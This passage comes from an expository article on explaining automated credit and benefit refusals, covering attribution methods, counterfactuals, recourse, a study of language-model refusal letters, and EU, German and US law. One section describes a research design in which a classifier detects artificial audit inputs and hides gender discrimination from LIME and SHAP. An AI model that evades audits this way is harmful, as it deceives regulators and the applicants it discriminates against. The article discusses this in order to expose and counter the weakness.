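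A lender can avoid this by applying the methods to the decision instead of the score. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, both SHAP and LIME give income a share of exactly 0 and attribute the whole refusal to missed payments. That works here because income never changes the outcome. In general, though, a yes or no doesn't show how close an applicant came to approval, and many lenders would rather explain the score. A counterfactual explanation addresses the threshold more directly by stating which changes would have led to approval.

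### What people learn from an attribution

The experiment that made LIME well known suggests that attributions can greatly help someone check a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning ten of its predictions on other photographs. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

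Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture LIME had identified as important, only 3 still trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

This is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude mistake, but the conditions were favourable. The students had technical training, they saw ten cases side by side, including the errors, and nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything. A refused applicant sees only one case and does not know how the model treats anyone else. The students also knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf rather than a husky. If a notice cites "length of residence", most applicants cannot tell whether it is a sensible predictor of repayment or as irrelevant as the snow.

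### Models built to deceive the explanation

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest lender could fool both explanation methods. Both run the model on artificial cases, which often look odd. A program that changes the entries in a file independently may produce a file for a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and a model can learn to recognise such files.

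The researchers built a classifier with two parts and a detector that chose between them. The detector sent real cases to a part that discriminated and artificial-looking cases to a harmless part. In one test, which used records of 1,000 loan applicants in Germany, the classifier classified the real applicants by gender alone. When LIME tested it with artificial applicants, the harmless part handled them, so the explanations mostly gave an unrelated feature as the main reason. The trick was less reliable against SHAP, but it still concealed the discrimination in many cases.

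This deception would not work on the two-feature loan model, because all four combinations of income and missed payments occur among real people. It becomes easier as the number of features grows, because nearly every artificial file then contains an unlikely combination. A regulator with access to the model could defeat this particular design by testing the model on real applications, or on pairs of realistic applications that differ only in gender. An applicant has no such access and cannot tell a deceptive notice from an honest one.

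### Honest methods that disagree

Explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output, even when no one is trying to deceive. Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had come across such conflicts in their own work. They also compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on news articles, photographs and tables of personal records. For the same output, the methods' results often differed in which features ranked highest, what order they came in, and whether each one raised or lowered the result.

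The data scientists had no principled way to settle the conflicts. Some used whichever method they preferred, and others chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying in lending because it favours plausible explanations, while the law requires accurate ones. The freedom to choose a method also gives a lender some control over which reasons it states. If one method ranks a potentially embarrassing factor third and another ranks it seventh, a lender that lists four reasons can leave the factor out by using the second method.

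Recent work suggests that better software will not remove these problems. Shanklin and colleagues found that standard tests of faithfulness can rank two explanations in opposite orders, so a lender cannot rely on testing alone to choose the right method. Popoola and Sheppard argue that methods which explain a model from the outside can never certify that it reasons fairly. They imagine two loan applicants who are identical except that they belong to different groups. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one of them. Standard checks on outcomes would miss this. They argue that, without assumptions about how the features influence one another, records of inputs and outputs cannot show whether group membership caused the difference.

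That conclusion is about proving a model fair, which Regulation B does not require a notice to do. An honest lender can still use Shapley values to find out that missed payments lowered an applicant's score the most. But when the applicant suspects discrimination, an attribution from the lender should count as weak evidence of fairness, since the lender chose the model, the method and the starting point.

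### Federal guidance on complex models

The CFPB explained how it reads the law on complex models in two circulars. The first, in May 2022, dealt with lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. According to the circular, a lender may not use a model if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusals, and not understanding the model is no defence.

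The second circular, issued in September 2023, covered the regulation's sample forms, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest item if it did not describe the real reason. If a model had counted an applicant's profession against them, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be accurate enough. A lender that had reacted to particular purchases should give details, such as the kind of goods or the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history".

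On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, saying it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and reduce the burden on companies. The withdrawal did not change the regulation or the act, which still entitles applicants to specific reasons. In November 2025 the agency proposed amending Regulation B's provisions on discrimination claims based on statistical effects, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, but not its provisions on reasons. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002—Sample Notification Forms* shows that the regulation still included its sample refusal forms in August 2026.

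The withdrawal probably matters less in practice than it might seem to, but its effect is not negligible. A court could reach the 2022 circular's conclusion from the official comments alone, because a lender that does not know which factors produced a refusal cannot accurately describe them. The withdrawal did remove the agency's explicit warning that a lender in that position must not use the model. The comments still in force date from the time of scorecards, and the methods they recommend assume that each feature has its own points.

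### Colorado's new rules

Colorado will require a similar warning for many kinds of decision besides credit. Its Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. It applies to automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or public benefits. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an organisation that makes an unfavourable decision with such a system will have 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language.

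"We used an automated score, and an employee reviewed it" describes a system's role in a decision but doesn't explain why the applicant failed. Colorado's attorney general has to fill in the details, and the state Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would require the principal reasons as well as the system's role. An organisation that cannot explain those reasons accurately would not comply.

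In some respects the August draft requires more than Regulation B does. If a reason is based on a score, the notice must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a tenant has to pay a double deposit because a system rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score. If a reason is based on an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the data that led to it. A rejected job applicant would learn that the system had inferred their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location, and could object to that much more easily than to "employment history" alone. Other examples are less demanding. The draft accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason, which would not help a patient understand what went wrong.

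Refused borrowers would benefit less from the August draft than others would. A lender that sends the federal notice would not have to write a second set of reasons, and would only have to add information about the system, the data and the applicant's rights. The stricter requirements would apply to financial decisions for which the lender sends no federal notice. The draft's example is a bank that passes a customer's credit card debt to a collection agency because a system has inferred that the customer is unlikely to pay.

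The details may still change. The department issued an interim draft on 6 October and took comments until 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that parts of the draft still went beyond the act and that companies needed at least another twelve months. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the starting date as 1 January 2027. The act gives applicants no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the attorney general must first give an organisation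 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected.

Applicants will be able to correct factual errors in the data and, after an unfavourable decision, ask for a person to reconsider it. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the right to correction does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have the record corrected if the lender has recorded an on-time payment as missed, but if the record is accurate and they think 30 is an unfair score for someone who missed two payments on a low income, they have to persuade the reviewer.

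## A refused loan explained by what would have changed it

A US lender can satisfy the law by giving "missed payments" as the reason for refusing a loan, without saying how much they mattered. A counterfactual explanation is more specific because it states a change to the application that would have changed the decision, such as "If you had missed no payments, we would have approved your loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that organisations give such statements to anyone who asks about an automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000.

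### Finding the smallest change

The proposal borrows from philosophers such as David Lewis, who analysed "if" statements by imagining the possible world closest to ours in which the condition holds. For a refused loan, the world to look for is one in which the lender approves an application that differs as little as possible from the real one. A program can search for it just by running the model, so nobody has to interpret the model's internal numbers. The search leaves those numbers alone and adjusts the application x, looking for the altered version x′ that solves

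min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered application, y′ is the output the applicant wanted, and d is the distance between the original and altered applications. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the application. The program raises λ step by step, giving the first term more weight, until the output is close enough to y′.

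Features come in different units, so the program needs a common scale on which to compare, say, £5,000 of income with a year in the same job. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

which divides the change in each feature k by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds up the results. To find the MAD, take the median value of the feature across a group of people, measure how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. A rise of £5,000 therefore counts as a small change if incomes vary widely.

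This distance favours explanations that change few features. Suppose an applicant could reach the target by changing one feature by 2 units or two features by 1 unit each. Both options have a distance of 2. If the formula squared the changes, the distances would be 4 and 2, so the program would tend to change every feature a little. Without squaring, spreading a change over several features doesn't reduce the distance, and the shortest distance usually comes from changing the feature that moves the score most per unit of distance.

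Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. When they used squared changes without putting the variables on a common scale, the program produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although US averages normally run from 0 to 4. With the formula above, it changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades, and it also changed race for the two black students among the five in the example.

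An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, so the target for the applicant with a low income and missed payments is 1. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, each feature has a MAD of one half, so changing either feature adds 2 to the distance.

| Change to the application | Score | Decision | Distance | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Refuse | 0 | λ |
| Higher income | 50 | Refuse | 2 | λ + 2 |
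| No missed payments | 60 | Approve | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 70 | Approve | 4 | 4 |

Changing nothing gives the lowest total while λ is below 2, and clearing the missed payments does once λ passes 2. Raising income alone never gives the lowest total, because the applicant would still be 5 points short.

### What the applicant learns

Wachter and colleagues claim that counterfactuals can help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it and show them what to change next time. Counterfactuals suit lay readers because they explain, using only one or two familiar facts, why someone got this result instead of the one they hoped for. They also have to state which way and by how much those facts would have had to differ, which a US refusal notice need not do. They reveal little about the model, so a lender worried about trade secrets has less reason to withhold them.

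But a clear counterfactual, like any other explanation, may not justify the decision. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who believes Capricorns are more trustworthy. If a lender's model favoured Capricorns, "If you had been born in early January, we would have approved your loan" would be true, short and easy to understand, but it would not justify refusing the loan.

A counterfactual also gives only a partial understanding of a decision, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. One that changes somebody's race, as happened with the law students, shows that race affected the result, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show whether race affected it. Similarly, a counterfactual can draw attention to a wrong entry only if it mentions that entry.

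### Who chooses the counterfactual

Only two changes would have secured the loan in the example, and one includes the other. An application with 50 features may have thousands of successful changes, and someone has to decide which ones to tell the applicant about. Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the closest one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that lenders base this choice on assumptions they rarely examine.

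A lender may assume that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, and the lender writes to a refused applicant advising a higher income. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their income rises but their length of employment resets, so they may be refused again. An applicant who waits for a pay rise in their current job improves both features, and may succeed with a smaller rise than the lender suggested. The letter could mislead the applicant who changes jobs even if everything in it is true, because it doesn't mention that length of employment counted.

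The common scale is also weak because it reflects how features vary in the lender's data, not how hard they are to change. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data makes an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data makes it equivalent to $10,000. The two could give the same person different advice, and neither figure reflects whether that person can get a raise. The lender also doesn't know what else the person wants. Someone may need a new job for its health insurance, even if staying in the current one would help them get the loan.

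With some models, an applicant's chances also don't rise steadily between the present application and the proposed one. A model may score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant who overshoots the target can end up worse off. A counterfactual that leads to approval for an expensive loan may be no help to a borrower who wants a cheap one, and a lender could choose the counterfactual that earns it the most.

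Barocas and colleagues see no solution without drawbacks. To give advice that fits the person, the lender would need to know about their health, family and plans. Collecting that information would invade their privacy, which is part of the autonomy the explanation was meant to protect. If the lender instead offers many counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, it will eventually reveal the model. For an ordinary loan, three or four quite different counterfactuals seem a reasonable compromise. They let applicants use what they know about their own lives, and they reveal only a few points of a complicated model.

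A more serious problem is that the easiest change may not involve the most important reason for the decision. If the decision depended mainly on something nobody can alter, a search for easy changes will miss it and may leave applicants believing they could have changed the outcome. Applicants who suspect discrimination need to know about the features they can't change, which a helpful adviser would leave out.

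### Searching for changes a person can make

Recourse is a narrower goal than explanation, and a program can search for it directly. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the change a that solves

min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains only changes open to this person. It excludes lowering their age, and it allows gaining a doctorate but not losing one. The method works for linear models, such as scorecards, in which each feature adds its own points. In the paper's experiments, a solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that none exists. The method can also list several options. In a made-up example, a refused applicant could cut their credit cards from five to three or reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

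The proof that no change exists is the most valuable part, because an ordinary search that finds nothing may have missed something. The two-feature loan model isn't linear, but it is small enough to check by hand. The counterfactual "no missed payments" describes a different past. If the lender looks only at the last twelve months, the applicant can reach a score of 60 by paying on time for a year. If the lender counts missed payments for ever, that feature can only get worse, and a higher income raises the score only to 50. The counterfactual is still true, but the applicant has no recourse. With a pass mark of 50 instead of 55, a higher income would have been enough. Ustun and colleagues point out that even simple, transparent models can leave people without recourse, and that ordinary choices such as the threshold affect how many.

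They do not conclude that lenders should drop every feature people cannot change. Such features can make a model more accurate or harder to manipulate, and a linear model that uses one does not necessarily deny anybody recourse. A lender can run the search on a sample of applicants before adopting the model to see how many would have no way to get approved.

Both the counterfactual search and this one treat each feature as something a person could change without affecting the others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how that assumption can mislead. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. People looking for a home save 30 per cent of their salary, so a raise also increases the balance.

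| Plan | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Raise the salary only | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the balance only | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise the salary and save 30 per cent of the extra | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A lender that bases its letter on the nearest counterfactual might tell the applicant to earn another $25,000 a year when $10,000 would be enough. Side effects can also make the advice fail. In another example from Karimi and colleagues, a team moves a rice paddy uphill to improve its predicted yield, but the higher ground is colder and the prediction may not improve. They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if those features don't influence any others. Their alternative method searches over actions instead of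 features. It uses a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature affects the others, to work out how each action would change the whole application, then selects the one that gets the loan approved with the least effort.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the equations. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to lay people. An applicant who supports relatives may save nothing from a raise, so the $85,000 plan would fail for that person. Causal advice is therefore safest when the letter states its assumption: "A salary of $85,000 would be enough if you also save $3,000 of the increase."

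Advice that was correct when given can become outdated, because lenders retrain their models as the economy and borrowers change, and borrowers change partly by following the lender's advice. An applicant might pay on time for a year and return with a score of 60, only to find that the lender has raised the pass mark to 65. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep the old model for that person or agree by contract to approve the loan if they meet the stated terms within a set period. The lender might then have to honour the promise in a recession, when the same borrower has become a worse risk, but a time limit reduces this danger. A lender that will not promise anything should at least say that its requirements may change, because the applicant may spend a year trying to meet them.

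### The ethical case for recourse

*From Explanation to Recommendation* argues that recourse recommends actions rather than explaining decisions, and proposes judging it by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be. Either view of recourse still needs an argument for why a lender should offer it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family. A refusal upsets the whole plan, and a person who doesn't know how to reverse the refusal cannot sensibly make a new plan.

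Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse as more than a way to reverse a single decision. They use the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides a benefit across a range of possible circumstances. A friend, for example, would still treat you well if your luck changed. People who have recourse know that if an algorithm or a bureaucracy decides against them, they will have some way to put things right. This security is worth most to people with little to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a Federal Reserve finding that 46 per cent of US adults could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. They also offer an argument based on dignity rather than benefits, that respecting people means treating them as able to plan their own lives, which requires rules they can understand and respond to.

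The argument explains persuasively why recourse is valuable even when the refusal was correct, but it does not show that every refusal should be reversible. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano discuss a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor, and doubt that recommending risky surgery would be kind, because people may blame themselves for not following advice that nobody could reasonably follow. A decision can also offer recourse and still rest on a bad reason. They mention a CV-screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared, which was an absurd rule even though applicants could change their names to meet it.

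They also object to programmers deciding alone what people can change. Opening a savings account is easy for most applicants but may be impossible for an undocumented immigrant. Practical pieces of advice can also conflict, as when a lender wants a borrower to study for a degree and pay off debt at the same time. They would instead have experts and affected people decide which changes are acceptable. Their sample letter lists the changes that would lead to approval, explains how to appeal if an applicant's record should already show those changes, and gives everyone else a deadline for making them.

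### A true reason that leads to a second refusal

All these methods test a change on the model before they recommend it. A language model that writes a refusal letter may recommend a change without testing it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies a setup in which fixed written rules make the decision and a language model only explains it, so the cause of each refusal is known.

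In one case, an invented family applies for US public housing. It has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a suitable home, and the rules exclude families for either reason. The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application and explained, correctly and with the right citation, that the assets were over the limit. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home. A counterfactual search would have tested the application with lower assets, found that it was still refused, and reported that both facts had to change.

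The study calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. For example, advising a student who wants one kind of grant to apply for another does not give recourse. Whether one true reason is enough depends only on the written rules. A reason here is any minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal. Citing one reason gives recourse only if it shares a changeable fact with every other reason. Suppose an office system blocks a file because the user is outside the finance team and the file is confidential, and also because the user is outside the finance team and the building is closed. Joining the finance team removes both reasons, so citing either one in full is enough. The reasons based on the family's assets and its home have no fact in common, so neither is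 enough alone.

Arunkumar V turned seven rule systems into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, at least 95 per cent of refusals with two or more reasons could not be reversed by addressing any one reason alone. The exception was an access system whose reasons all shared a fact about the user's role. Arunkumar V then drew 420 refusals, half of them with several reasons, and had 20 language models write 141,750 explanations. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program calculated whether changing them could reverse the decision. Arunkumar V also labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the resulting verdicts matched the automated ones 95 per cent of the time.

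For refusals with several reasons, the share of explanations that gave recourse ranged from 23 per cent for Gemma-3-12B to 99 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. More reasons made the task harder for every group of models.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Four open models that reasoned first | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
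| Two | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Checking whether the stated reason was true did almost nothing to reveal the failures. Given one explanation that offered recourse and one that did not, this check would favour the one that did 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Language models judging whether the reasons were correct did little better, at 56 to 62 per cent. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna reached 97 per cent, but a weaker judge reached only 67. This matters for US refusal notices, which must be accurate but seldom list more than four reasons. An applicant with five independent reasons for refusal could fix the four listed and be refused again.

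The most obvious remedy, asking the model to say exactly what the person would need to change, did not help the three small models tested, whose results stayed within 6 percentage points of where they started. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal worked much better. It raised the scores of all 14 open models that had been below 90 per cent, by between 14 and 61 points, but the explanations were longer and often included irrelevant facts. Asking for a letter to the applicant, of any length, also helped most of the small models, mainly because they wrote more. When the researcher computed the full list of reasons and put it in the prompt, the three small models averaged 95 per cent. An agency that already runs its rules as a program can do the same and use the language model only to word the explanation.

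These figures overstate how good the explanations are, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar V therefore also tested the suggested changes themselves. When the three small models had to say what to change, most of their answers proposed something definite, but making exactly those changes reversed the decision in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

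Some applicants are refused public housing because of something they cannot change, such as a lifetime place on the sex offender register. Among all the combinations of facts that give several reasons for refusal, 86 per cent include a fact like this that is enough on its own to exclude the applicant. That figure counts every combination equally, so it is not the percentage of real applicants affected. Applicants in this position need to hear that no change would help, but the study did not measure whether the language models told them so.

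## A refused phone contract in Austria: what European courts require of an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested that telling people what would have changed a decision can help satisfy a legal duty to explain it. The duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the regulation does not define the phrase. The Court interpreted it in February 2025 in case C-203/22, which began with the refusal of a mobile phone contract for €10 a month.

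### A good credit rating and a refusal

An Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer identified in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that rates how likely people are to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

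According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B had sent CK a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at its prediction. D&B disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already fulfilled its duty, so CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

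The administrative court appointed an expert to determine what D&B had to tell CK. According to the expert, D&B would have to disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

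The score that D&B sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. D&B may therefore have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal, which gave the court reason to want the explanation checked. The administrative court paused the case and asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know.

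### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice held that CK could require D&B to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result. It started from the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which varies between languages. Some versions emphasise that the information must be useful or relevant, others that it must be important, and the English "meaningful" can suggest that it is both understandable and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It added that another GDPR article requires companies to communicate concisely, intelligibly and in plain language.

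The Court's most important argument rests on the purpose of the right to an explanation. Article 22(3) of the GDPR allows people to express their view of certain automated decisions and to contest them. People cannot do this effectively without knowing the reasons for a decision, so the Court requires an explanation that helps them do it. The same information may also help somebody plan a new application, but the Court designed the duty to help people contest decisions.

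The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. D&B could not meet this requirement by clearly describing a calculation that played no part in the refusal. If the administrative court confirmed that there were two results, the company would have to explain the difference between them and how it had reached the one it used. Describing the wrong calculation would resemble the language model's claim to have carried the 1, except that nobody could justify D&B's explanation by checking the sum.

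An explanation must be concise and intelligible as well as faithful. The Court therefore ruled out simply handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, even though both could be accurate. A printout of all the numbers in a neural network would fail for the same reason. A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The US consumer finance regulator told lenders much the same in a 2022 circular, which it later withdrew.

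The explanation must enable people to understand which of their personal data the system used and, according to the Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. For credit assessments like CK's, the Court suggested that the administrative court might accept information on how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is what a counterfactual explanation provides.

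A single counterfactual may still not be enough, because it need not mention all the data the model used. A company that wants to be safe should list that data as well as describe the change that would have altered the decision.

The Court was less generous about letting CK check D&B's explanation. The administrative court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can establish that it is accurate. The Court replied that a different part of Article 15 allowed CK to inspect her personal data and make sure that they were correct. CK has a right to a faithful explanation, but the Court did not require D&B to give her the means to test whether its explanation was true, so she would normally have to trust it.

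### Who gets to see a trade secret

The Court addressed that problem when it ruled on D&B's trade-secret argument. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

Austrian law denied people access to their data, as a rule, if access would compromise a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. Trade secrets can limit what a person learns, but they should not be a reason to refuse all information.

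This arrangement lets an expert compare the explanation with the model without the model being made public. In CK's case, an official who saw both calculations could find out why a customer with a very good score had failed the assessment. But the procedure helps only people who pursue their complaint, and it can be slow. The Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years after the Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour, and the Vienna court still had to apply that answer.

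### The dispute over a right to explanation

CK's case resolved most of an academic dispute that began before the GDPR applied. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would in effect create a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could find out, for example, which features mattered most.

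Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in a 2017 article, arguing that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They distinguished information about how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. Only recital 71 of the GDPR expressly mentions an explanation of a decision already reached. Recitals are introductory passages that help readers interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

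The wording of the binding articles also supported their view. Articles 13, 14 and 15 all use the phrase "the logic involved", but Articles 13 and 14 cover what companies must disclose around the time they obtain somebody's data, usually before any decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that Article 15 also gave people a right only to general information about the system, which they called a "right to be informed".

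Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that "meaningful" has to mean meaningful to the person, and that the information should at least help people exercise their rights. They also doubted that explaining a system and explaining a decision were as separate as their opponents claimed. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands the model and knows the input can work out the decision. For example, an applicant can find their own score in the table for the two-feature loan model. Doing the same with a large neural network would be much harder.

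The Court of Justice found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the mechanism works and the result in the person's case. This contradicts the central conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, and the Court's reasoning from purpose is close to Selbst and Powles's. The Court used recital 71 to interpret the binding article, so it did not need the recital to create a right by itself.

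Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were still correct to warn that the right applies narrowly. The Court recognised it for decisions under Article 22(1), which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 requires information "at least in those cases", which could allow a broader duty. But a lender whose employees really make the final decisions can argue that it owes no such explanation.

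### When a score is already a decision

The trigger is especially awkward when one company calculates a score and another uses it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, reports that it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv's report on complaints. Banks, phone companies and landlords use its scores. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"; Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

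In December 2023, in a case about a refused loan, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision. It is when the company that receives the score relies on it heavily in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant might have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could deny having decided anything.

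Suppose the lender in the loan example bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below 55. The agency would have made the decision when it calculated the applicant's score of 30, and it would owe the applicant the explanation. The ruling also affects whether the agency may produce such scores, because Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

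A refused applicant who wanted an explanation from the agency still had to show that the bank had relied on the score, and only the bank knew whether it had.

### The German judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this difficulty on 21 October 2026, in four cases where people had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the first. In October 2023 a man received a letter listing the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months. The letter gave the probability that he would meet his obligations and graded several types of data, such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". For enquiries from one bank, the probability varied between 2.13 and 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why.

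A higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell him, among other things, how it weighted the most influential criteria and how informative his score was. The Federal Court set this order aside and sent all four cases back to Dresden, so SCHUFA formally won. But the written reasons are more favourable to applicants than that result suggests. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they run to at least 30 pages in each case, with almost identical legal reasoning.

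The Federal Court agreed that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score. But it found that the Dresden court was wrong to treat the scores' effect on the people concerned as irrelevant. Under the Federal Court's reading, applicants can claim an explanation only if another company relied heavily on the score in dealing with them.

However, the court made this much easier to prove. Applicants need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable contractual decision followed soon after. Judges must then presume that the company relied heavily on the score unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that. Pfitzer notes that six higher regional courts had demanded more from applicants. SCHUFA could not defeat the presumption just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not show how much weight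 they give the score in practice.

Once the presumption holds, SCHUFA must go beyond a table of grades and explain the criteria it used to grade each type of data and how it weighted the types against one another. It must also explain obvious discrepancies, such as one bank receiving very different probabilities for the same man. It does not have to disclose its full formula or describe each step of the calculation.

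SCHUFA had argued that explanations like these would reveal a trade secret. In 2014, under an older data protection law, the Federal Court had protected SCHUFA's formula, its weights and the way it formed comparison groups (Blasek, 2025). This time the court rejected the general objection. If SCHUFA wants to keep a particular detail secret, a court or data protection authority will have to weigh that secret against the applicant's interest, as the Court of Justice required in CK's case.

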